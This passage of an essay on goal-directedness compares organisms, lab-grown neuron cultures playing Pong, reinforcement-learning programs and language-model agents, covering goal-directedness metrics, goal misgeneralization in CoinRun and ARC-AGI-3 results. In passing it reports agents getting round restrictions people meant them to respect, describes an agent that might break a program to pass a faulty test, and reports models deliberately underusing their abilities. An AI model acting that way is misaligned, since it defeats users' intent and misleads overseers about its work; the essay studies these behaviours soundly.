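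This is a good defence of publishing the calculation. It includes the numbers of genes, cells and hours, so anyone can replace one of them and get a new result in a few lines, which is impossible with a bare claim that flatworms are intelligent. But publishing the null model doesn't make it the right one. Readers who see only the final figures, 2 for an amoeba and 21 for a flatworm, will also naturally take them for a ranking.

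We can learn very little about amoebae and worms from the 19-point gap between their scores, because the two scores use different null models. The amoeba is compared with a real cell that wanders, and the worm with an imaginary one that tests gene combinations without keeping the results. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose comparing two systems by subtracting one *K* from the other, but this removes the effect of the null model only if both systems have the same one.

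Within a single species, it is easy to score both groups against the same blind searcher. If some worms took 74 days to recover in barium and others took 37, the slower group's *K* would be lower by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, whichever blind searcher was used. But the blind searcher then cancels out of the calculation, and a biologist could simply report that one group took twice as long. Between a worm and a computer program, it cancels out only if both face the same task, with the same moves and the same resources needed for each move.

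## Living and artificial systems given the same task

Researchers have come close to giving living and artificial systems the same task in two cases. Brain cells and learning programs played a video game, and children and learning programs looked for food in a virtual arena. Only the arena task includes obstacles, which James's test requires.

### Neurons that play Pong

In Pong, a player slides a paddle up and down to return a moving ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) described DishBrain, a system in which a layer of about a million brain cells controls the paddle. The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip covered with electrodes.

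1. Eight electrodes delivered the ball's position. The choice of electrode depended on the ball's height relative to the paddle. The pulses came 4 times a second when the ball was at the far wall and 40 times a second when it reached the paddle's side.
2. Other electrodes recorded two "motor" regions. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second.
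4. After a miss, the electrodes gave pulses at twice the voltage, at random places and times, for four seconds. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

Brain cells have no obvious reason to return a ball, so Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, the theory that self-organizing systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should learn to return the ball because they receive regular signals after a hit and random ones after a miss.

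Over 239 sessions of 20 minutes, both kinds of culture returned the ball more often in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. None of the controls improved, whether they were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, or a simulated paddle that moved at random. The chips without cells were important because the researchers had found in a pilot study that their software sometimes counted its own pulses as neural activity. They then made it ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

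Kagan and colleagues also varied the feedback. When silence replaced the signals after hits and misses, the cultures did better than with no feedback at all, but they didn't improve significantly during a session. When the ball just bounced off the back wall after a miss, they didn't learn, although they still received signals about its position. The cultures also seemed to keep little or nothing of what they had learned from one session to the next.

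The researchers mention an explanation that doesn't require the cells to expect anything. Regular pulses may strengthen whatever connections were active during a hit, and random pulses may break up those active during a miss. The culture would then keep what works and change the rest at random, much like Ashby's homeostat. The evidence for the free energy account is mixed. The cells' firing became more disordered after random pulses, as the theory predicts, but even more so after silence, although they learned less from it.

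### Seventy rallies each

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared the cultures with three programs that use deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network adjusts itself to collect more reward. One program, DQN, estimates the value of each possible action. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust how likely they are to take each action. A culture played about 69 rallies in a session, so each program got 70, and the researchers trained 150 copies of each program.

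They also tried three input formats. One was a 40-by-40-pixel image of what had changed since the previous frame. Another gave the coordinates of the paddle and the ball. The simplest gave only the ball's position, with its height given as one of eight bands.

Human cells averaged 0.65 hits per rally in the first five minutes and 0.85 in the last 15. Mouse cells went from 0.72 to 0.85. The table gives the programs' averages for equivalent parts of their training.

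| Program | Image | Paddle and ball | Ball only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.71, then 0.74 | 0.71, then 0.72 | 0.69, then 0.69 |
| A2C | 0.71, then 0.74 | 0.72, then 0.72 | 0.77, then 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.72, then 0.71 | 0.74, then 0.73 | 0.70, then 0.71 |

The cultures' lead at the end is statistically significant but small. If a player returns every ball with the same probability *p*, it averages *p*/(1 − *p*) hits per rally. An average of 0.85 corresponds to returning about 46% of balls, and 0.74 to about 42%. The cultures had no lead on some other measures. Mouse cells missed the serve 50.2% of the time and DQN with images 50.1%. Rallies of three or more hits were more common for A2C with the ball's position (12.7%) than for human cells (10.4%).

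Khajehnejad and colleagues also report that the human cells improved by 82% on average, against 22–30% for the programs with images. These figures are misleading because they average the percentage change in each session. A player that goes from 0.5 to 1 in one session and from 1 to 0.5 in another has gained 100% and lost 50%, an average "improvement" of 25%, although it is no better overall. By this measure PPO with images improved by 22%, though its average score fell slightly. The human cells' average score rose by 31%, still far more than any program's.

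### What seventy rallies leave out

The comparison matches the number of rallies but little else. The programs began with random connections, whereas the cultures had been growing theirs for weeks. The researchers did not measure energy use, though they expect neurons to need far less. They tuned the programs by searching through settings such as the learning rate, and remarked that cultures arguably don't need such tuning. But Kagan and colleagues had refined the cultures' set-up over three pilot studies, including one in which an algorithm chose among layouts of the motor regions.

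The difference in sensory input may matter most. In Kagan and colleagues' description, the active electrode depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, so a culture could do well just by moving the paddle towards the ball. The ball-only format, which the researchers meant as the closest match to the cultures' input, apparently gave a program the ball's height on the court but not the paddle's. A program with no memory can't tell from this whether to move up or down. The paddle-and-ball format covered both the ball and the paddle, but only as changes since the previous frame. These handicaps could explain why simpler input helped the programs so little.

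Another program, which used active inference, did much better. Active inference is based on the same theory as the cultures' feedback. The program had a built-in model of the game with 2,368 possible states (37 × 8 × 8), which included the paddle's position. It matched and sometimes beat the human cells with a memory of seven past steps, but did not improve significantly with a memory of three. Learning this quickly therefore does not require living cells, although the program was given a model of the game and the cells were not.

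The ranking also depends on how many rallies are played. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, the published version of the comparison, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) trained the programs with images for tens of thousands of rallies, and all three overtook the cultures. The cells are ahead after 70 rallies, but the programs probably lead by 50,000. Someone who values fast learning could therefore reasonably rank them differently from someone who values skilled play.

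Nobody knows how well a culture would play after ten thousand rallies. That much practice would take about 48 hours, and in early tests the cells didn't tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half. DQN, A2C and PPO also aren't the quickest learners available. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that programs that learn a model of their surroundings can need fewer attempts, but the main comparison did not include one.

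The 2025 version adds recordings of how the cultures changed during play. Activity across 30 representative recording channels was more correlated in the last two minutes of a game than in the first two, but there was no such increase during rest periods. The cells received no pulses while resting, though, so this comparison can't separate the effect of playing from that of stimulation. Recordings from cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback would help separate the two.

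Other laboratories can now run such experiments more easily. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, list commercial systems such as the CL-1 from Cortical Labs, which employed several of the DishBrain researchers, and cultures that scientists can use over the internet. They also report that the field lacks agreed benchmarks and that performance measures vary between experiments. A higher score in a newer experiment may therefore reflect a different measure rather than a better player.

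### Are the cultures sentient?

Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Other neuroscientists objected to the word, and in 2023 the team published a reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. As its title suggests, part of the dispute is about what "sentient" means. A *Stentor* that gets used to being jolted is probably sentient too by the team's definition, but most people take the word to mean that a creature can feel something.

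The difference has ethical consequences, since people may have obligations to a culture that can suffer. *Playing Brains* discusses the ethical challenges of DishBrain, and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* discusses conscious experience in such networks. The Pong scores don't show whether the cultures have such experience, because they are evidence only of learning, and the programs learned too. The 2025 paper credits the cultures with "simple biological intelligence" instead, which fits the evidence better.

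### Köhler's detours

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied problem-solving, mostly in chimpanzees, on Tenerife during the First World War. His 1917 book, later translated as *The Mentality of Apes*, also describes simple detours by other animals. He put food behind a fence, so that the animal had to turn away from the food to reach it.

A dog turned round almost at once and ran to the food in a smooth curve. But when Köhler dropped the food just beyond the fence, close to her nose, she stayed there and pushed at the wire. Hens ran back and forth along the fence and got round it mainly when they happened to run past the end. A fifteen-month-old girl who had only recently learned to walk was placed in a dead end, where she looked around and then ran round to the object she wanted.

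Köhler thought that a single smooth run showed that an animal understood the layout, while a chance success consisted of unrelated movements. This distinction helps answer the objection that James's frog might only be thrashing about. A dog and a hen can both reach the food, but their paths look different. The dog's path doesn't show that she worked out the route on the spot, since she had presumably gone round plenty of fences before.

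### Children and programs in the same arena

The Animal-AI environment turns experiments like Köhler's into a computer game. The player moves through a three-dimensional arena to reach green or yellow "fruit", which may be behind a wall, inside a box or out of sight. For a 2019 competition, programmers received the arena and its objects to train with but did not see the 300 test tasks.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared children aged six to ten with programs from the competition on 40 of these tasks. It included only players that passed at least two of the four easiest tasks, which left 52 of 59 children and 30 of 54 programs. This rule favoured the programs because it removed far more weak players from their group.

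On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The best program earned 49%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing between visible rewards. The children did significantly better on the tasks with walls and other fixed obstacles, including the detour tasks, and no program reached the average pass mark there.

Small changes also affected the programs. They scored very differently on a simple fetching task and a similar one in which the walls and floor had unusual colours. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the programs were relying on irrelevant features of the scene. They also point to two versions of a detour task, only one of which differed significantly from the original, but this is much weaker evidence than the colour result because the p-values were 0.03 and 0.05.

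The children had several advantages. They watched a two-minute video, could replay the practice rounds as often as they liked and had twice as long for each task. They also had years of experience with real objects, whereas the programs had experience only of a small virtual world. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a task that 42% of the children and none of the programs solved, and points out that children have already moved one thing by poking or pushing it with another. Some programs did have help from their designers. The competition's winner, for example, received a reward for moving upwards, which made it look for ramps.

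In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to large language models that could also process images, and reported that children still did better. Unlike the competition's programs, these models had not trained in the arena. They are also now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

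These averages don't show whether a player that got round a wall meant to. As a control, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) supplies programs that act at random to simulate chance performance. If a random program gets round a wall a third of the time, a child's success there is much weaker evidence of intent than success at a wall that random programs almost never get past. The game also records the player's position at every step, so researchers can look for the smooth paths that impressed Köhler.

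### Which task tests James's criterion?

Detour tasks test James's criterion, the ability to reach the same goal by different means, while Pong mostly tests learning. A Pong player starts without a working method and gradually acquires one. In a detour task, the subject may already know how to reach food by going straight to it, but a wall makes that method fail. The slime mould in its U-shaped trap faced the same kind of problem.

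| | Pong | Animal-AI detours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end, and who identified it | Returning the ball; the experimenters | Reaching the fruit; the designers |
| What blocked the usual path | Nothing | A wall or other fixed obstacle |
| New means | Changed firing in the cultures; changed connections in the programs | A route that may first lead away from the fruit |
| Had evolution, training or design prepared it? | The ability to learn, yes; the particular solution, no | Partly; children know real obstacles, and programs could practise with the same objects |
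| Simpler account | Feedback keeps the patterns that lead to hits and disrupts the others | The player wanders until the fruit is in view, or repeats a route that worked in a similar scene |

The culture's end is especially doubtful in Pong. The experimenters wanted hits, but if the free energy account is right, the culture's end is predictable input, and returning the ball is only a means. Swapping the feedback for hits and misses would test this, because a culture that seeks predictable input should then learn to miss the ball.

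A small change could also turn Pong into a test of James's criterion. Once a culture or program plays well, the experimenter could swap the controls so that the signal for up moves the paddle down, much as Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat. The player's usual method would then move the paddle the wrong way, and the experimenter could count how many rallies it needs to recover. That count could be compared with how many rallies a beginner needs to learn the game with the swapped controls, because a player that recovers no faster than a beginner learns has started again from scratch.

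## Language-model agents and the goals they pursue

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which generates text, and ordinary software that carries out the actions the text specifies and reports the results. Unlike a slime mould or a dish of neurons, it can be told what to aim for, and a user usually does this in plain English. The agent may still aim at something slightly different from what the user wants, so the instruction alone doesn't establish which end stays fixed.

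### Where the end comes from

An agent's goals come from its training and its instructions. During training, developers adjust the numbers inside the model (its weights), first so that it predicts large amounts of text and then, typically, so that it produces more of the answers and actions they approve of. This gives the model tendencies that it brings to every task, such as being helpful or keeping its answers short. The instructions then supply a goal for the task at hand. The next user can replace that goal by writing a sentence, which nobody can do with a frog's need for air.

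*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on using agents in cosmology, describes each step an agent takes as

*a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *G*, *T*, *C*ₜ₋₁).

The agent draws its next action, *a*ₜ, from a probability distribution, *π*, that depends on the goal *G*, the available tools *T* and the context *C*, which includes what has happened so far. If a search of one database returns an error, the error message becomes part of the context and can make a search of a second database more likely, while the goal and the model's weights stay the same.

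Designers sometimes instruct an agent to try another approach when one fails. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent that plays DiscoveryWorld, a game about doing science. The agent has to predict the state that will follow each action, and one instruction reads "If the last action failed, change strategy." This is close to James's criterion, and although the designers specify when to switch, the agent has to come up with the new strategy. Finding another route isn't always welcome, since agents have sometimes reached an assigned goal by getting round restrictions that people meant them to respect.

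### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a criterion very like James's. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers cared less about price.

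One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. Choosing left gives it the 0.70 chance, because it will usually slide right. A mouse that learns about the ice and starts choosing left has kept its end and reversed its means.

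A thermostat fails this test because it would keep working the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Their policies stay fixed after training, but retraining them in the changed world would produce different policies.

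This distinction helps with prepared responses in general. A headless frog would probably keep wiping even if that spread the acid, so its spinal cord is not an agent by this definition, though the cord and the evolution that shaped it might together be one. Ashby's homeostat seems to be an agent even without its designer, because it replaces its own settings when they have the wrong effect.

A language model's weights are also usually frozen while it works, but its context can change. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that explores a business database by changing a field in a record and looking for changes it did not make. If editing an item's quantity also changes the total, the agent writes down a rule connecting the two. When the database starts to behave differently, the agent can add, refine or retire rules. Nobody updates the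 language model, so all the adaptation takes place in the list of rules. The model alone may not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but there is a good case that the model and its list together are one.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

James's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how goal-directed a system is. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do.

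Suppose a chooser faces four doors and takes the best one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

1. Choose a candidate goal, here getting the best door.
2. Consider everyone who would succeed as often as this chooser, and take the one whose behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. That model also predicts 85% for the best door and 5% for each other door.
3. Compare its predictions with those of a model that assumes no goal and gives every door 25%.

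The score is the average advantage of the first model over the second, in bits:

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.25) + 0.15 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 1.50 − 0.35 = 1.15.

The chooser scores about 1.15 bits. Always taking the best door would score the maximum of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and choosing at random would score 0.

The score depends on which goal is being tested. Suppose the chooser's "mistakes", which make up 15% of its choices, are all visits to one other door. The goal of reaching the best door still scores 1.15, but a goal that ranks the other door just behind the best one predicts the behaviour better and scores about 1.39. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

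The possible score also grows with the number of decisions. Over ten choices, our 85% chooser scores about 11.5 bits, which is more than a perfect chooser can score in five. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer record contains more evidence. That interpretation is sensible, but it means the raw scores of a worm and a program facing different tasks don't show which is more goal-directed. A high score also doesn't show whether an agent is seeking something or avoiding it. In a choice between two directions, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because both are equally unlikely to be moving at random.

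In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave a program a goal on a small grid and gradually enlarged the area that counted as reaching it. The program always played as well as possible, but its goal-directedness score fell as the goal became easier, because success was weaker evidence that the program was pursuing it.

The main limitation for James's purposes is that the score covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. If the best door is always the third, a chooser that habitually takes the third door gets the same 1.15 bits. The experimenter has to move the prize to tell the habit from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that watching how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

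### Able but unwilling

A low score may mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They asked how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal, and calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

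In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement of a 10-centimetre block is typically off by about a centimetre. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to a quarter of a centimetre. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two make one of about 17.5. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 centimetres, but it averages 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured less well, and could average only 16, would score 1 if it did so.

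The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. Besides the tower, they used three larger tasks:

- *Cognitive effort*: divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, with the heights given.
- *Plan and execute*: also build the towers, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

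In tests run in March and April 2025, most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling models to "really go for it" helped, but they still fell well short of their full abilities.

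In another test, close to James's, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through. The model could then start again or give up. Models that rebuilt more tended to score higher on the main tasks, although the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

Everitt and colleagues call the shortfall a lack of willingness, but a second goal could produce the same result. Developers may have trained these models to finish promptly and keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. A model that stops after one measurement may be balancing two goals rather than pursuing one weakly. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and compare it to an animal that saves energy while looking for food. The tested models are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the ranking.

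### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, behaviour can't affect whether the goal is reached, so trying as hard as possible looks the same as moving at random. A mouse may search for cheese in a grid that contains none. A stone may, for the sake of argument, crave cheese but be unable to move. Or a black hole may replace the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

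MacDermott and colleagues can reply that they proved a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score for such a goal, so every possible behaviour is equally goal-directed. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might do better because it accounts for a system's limited abilities. But the stone's best possible result is the same as its random result, so their formula gives 0 divided by 0.

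This is less damaging than it sounds. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goals, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way. An experimenter can get evidence by adding cheese, or by moving the mouse to a place from which only one route leads to the black hole. Neither change would work for the stone, but its behaviour gave no reason to suspect a desire in the first place. The difficulty remains for Scheffler's seekers of the Holy Grail, because an experimenter can't supply the Grail.

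Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, about how finely to describe a goal, is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each extra condition makes a new goal, and the same behaviour usually fits many of them.

Powers's test can separate two descriptions of an agent's goal if an experimenter finds a disturbance that affects one and not the other. For example, suppose a user tells an agent to make a computer program pass its tests. The agent may be aiming for a working program or only for passing tests. If a test is faulty, an agent with the first aim should report the fault, while one with the second may break the program to pass that test. But each experiment rules out only some descriptions, and a more specific one is always possible.

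Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that nobody can measure a goal without first describing it, but some descriptions are better than others because they correctly predict what the system will do after the experimenter changes something.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that an agent can succeed at a task without revealing which goal it is pursuing is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin.

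The program had trained on many different levels, so it had repeatedly reached the same place by different means. During training, an observer applying James's criterion could have concluded equally well that its fixed end was the coin or the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues' score would also have been the same for both goals, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Observers could first distinguish the two goals when the coin was moved, and the program's behavior then counted against the goal the developers had intended.

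The CoinRun program was small and had learned from a single game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time through mazes that it could see in full as text. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model met the intermediate goal of fetching the key and then reached the final goal in every run.

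They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The last figure is the most informative, because an agent that ignored the key should take each path about half the time. The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because fewer than 3% of the agent's moves in that maze were wrong, and a random wrong move would often be towards the key anyway. The agent also succeeded slightly less often in the two-path maze with the key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

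The key may not have been a goal in its own right. The instructions explained what keys and doors were for, so the agent may have picked up the key in case it needed to open a door. Stating in the instructions that the maze has no doors would test this. If the agent still went for the key, precaution would be a poor explanation.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. This makes their study relevant to the part of James's proposal that later writers dropped. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They also recovered sequences of several planned moves. The agent's actions were mostly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

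A probe that finds the goal square's position inside the model is weak evidence that the agent has an "idea of the yet unrealized end," because the square is in the text given to the model. Finding the planned moves is better evidence, since they haven't happened yet. But a probe shows only that the model contains the information. To show that the plan guides the agent, as Juliet guides Romeo, researchers would have to alter the plan inside the model and see whether the agent moved differently.

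### Is biological flexibility still unparalleled?

In February 2026, Pezzulo and Levin wrote that many feats of living things remain "largely unparalleled" in current AI systems. They cited organisms' abilities to pursue goals they set for themselves, to still reach good outcomes when their surroundings or their own parts change, and to keep learning and looking for new problems. By December, AI systems had become far better at coping with new surroundings, but the evidence on the other abilities had changed much less.

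ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released the following month, at first supported Pezzulo and Levin. It consists of small puzzle games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, so it has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than the human standard, which is based on first-time players. In March, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51%.

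Of the later scores, those for July come from Zeng and colleagues, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those the foundation released on 4 December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Results from | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
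| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in what the agent can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the changes.

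The slime mould in its trap had a similar problem, since it too did much worse without a usable record of its own past.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the harness, the software surrounding the model. This is partly right. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it. But GPT-6 Astra also did eight times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard setup, so the model matters too. If the question is whether an artificial system can handle unfamiliar surroundings, the combined score is the relevant one, because the model and its harness are both artificial.

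The five questions have fairly short answers for an agent playing these games. The fixed end is to complete each level, a goal the designers chose and the agent has to discover. No one deliberately blocks a method that used to work, but the agent's plans can fail because its first ideas about the rules were wrong. The new means is a revised understanding of the rules and a new plan. Training prepared the agent to explore and reason, and presumably included text about many other games but not the solutions to these. Trial and error, the simplest alternative account, doesn't fit the best scores, because blind search would use far more moves than people do.

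The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus raised a different doubt. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model's results impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. A high average score doesn't measure robustness.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five questions in a row right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). An agent doing a long task may need every step to work, so even rare errors can ruin the result.

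The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on longer tasks. It measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, but that result is too old to show what current agents can do. The index also doesn't separate failures caused by unexpected obstacles from those caused by ordinary bad work.

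Mathematics provides a clearer case of new means. Faisal mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The end was fixed, but every earlier attempt to reach it had failed, so Claude can't have learned the proof in training. A person and a model found it together, so it isn't a pure example of machine flexibility, but it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can only repeat familiar solutions.

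"Largely unparalleled" is therefore out of date for changed surroundings, but it holds up better for changed parts. Levin's tadpoles learned using an eye on the tail, and his flatworms rebuilt their heads in a chemical that had destroyed the old ones. The closest parallel in these benchmarks is the loss of an agent's earlier reasoning, which lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. The agent makes up for part of the loss by writing notes, but it doesn't rebuild what is missing. A fairer comparison would remove a tool or part of the memory halfway through a game, once the agent had come to depend on it, and measure how far its play recovered.

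Continued learning falls in between. The agent that edits its list of database rules keeps what it has learned only in that list, whereas an animal's experience changes its brain. This difference may not matter for many purposes.

The benchmarks provide the least evidence about goals that a system sets for itself. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what counts as winning, which is more than most instructions require, but the designers set that goal beforehand, as the clients did for the freelance jobs. A system that abandoned its assigned task for one it found more interesting would score zero on all of these tests, however flexibly it pursued the new one.

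## What the cases share and whether the comparison is fair

These are the answers to the five questions for each of the main cases:

| System | Fixed end, and who identified it | Obstacle | New means | Prepared? | Simpler account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's spinal cord | Clean skin; experimenters | Amputated foot | The other foot | Yes, by evolution | Irritation sets off the next wipe |
| *Stentor* | Freedom from the irritant; experimenters | More irritant | Contracting, then leaving | Yes, by evolution | Stronger responses become likelier, then chance |
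| Slime mould | Sugar; experimenters | U-shaped trap | Retreat and detour | Yes, by evolution | Follows sugar, avoids slime |
| Homeostat | Magnets near the centre; Ashby | Reversed connection | New settings | The search, yes; the solution, no | Switches at random until stable |
| Marble | Bottom of the bowl; observer | Ridge | None | Nothing to prepare | Rolls downhill |
| Selection sort | Ascending order; programmers | Frozen cells | A swap elsewhere | Yes, by design | Each cell applies its rule |
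| Tadpole faces | Normal face; researchers | Defects caused by drugs | Remodelling | Partly | Local cues |
| Newt tubules | Usual size; researchers | Oversized cells | Fewer or bent cells | Partly | Growth stops at a set size |
| Tail-eyed tadpoles | Avoiding shocks; researchers | Natural eyes removed | Nerve to the spinal cord | Learning, yes; the tail eye, no | The brain learns from any useful signal |
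| Flatworms in barium | Working head; researchers | Blocked potassium channels | Altered gene activity | For odd voltages, probably; for barium, no | Cells correct their voltage |
| Brain cells playing Pong | Returning the ball; experimenters | None | Changed firing | Learning, yes; the solution, no | Feedback preserves what leads to hits |
| Players in the Animal-AI arena | Fruit; designers | Walls | A way round | Partly | Wandering, or a familiar route |
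| Language-model agent in ARC-AGI-3 | Completing levels; designers | Unknown rules | A revised plan | General skills, yes; the solutions, no | Trial and error, which doesn't fit the best scores |

Nearly every system passes some form of James's test. Only the marble fails outright, and the brain cells haven't really been tested, because nobody blocked a method that was already working for them. We therefore learn very little from a pass alone, and more from how the passes differ.

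In every row, someone other than the system identified the end. That doesn't make the ends imaginary, since Powers's test can show that a proposed end is wrong. But few of these experimenters compared the end they had in mind with an alternative.

The means vary more. The frog's spinal cord uses a movement it already has, while the homeostat finds settings that Ashby did not choose for the problem. Few people would call the homeostat cleverer than a frog on this basis, because a random switch reliably produces new behaviour.

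The table leaves out how many *kinds* of obstacle each system can overcome, mostly because experimenters tried only one or two. James's series of cuts gives a rough count for the frog, and an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to learn different rules for each game. Nobody has a comparable count for the slime mould or the newt's kidney, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems by breadth.

### How should preparation count?

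The AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it more training data. In his extreme example, a program stores a huge number of situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action. With enough recordings it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike the recordings.

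A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

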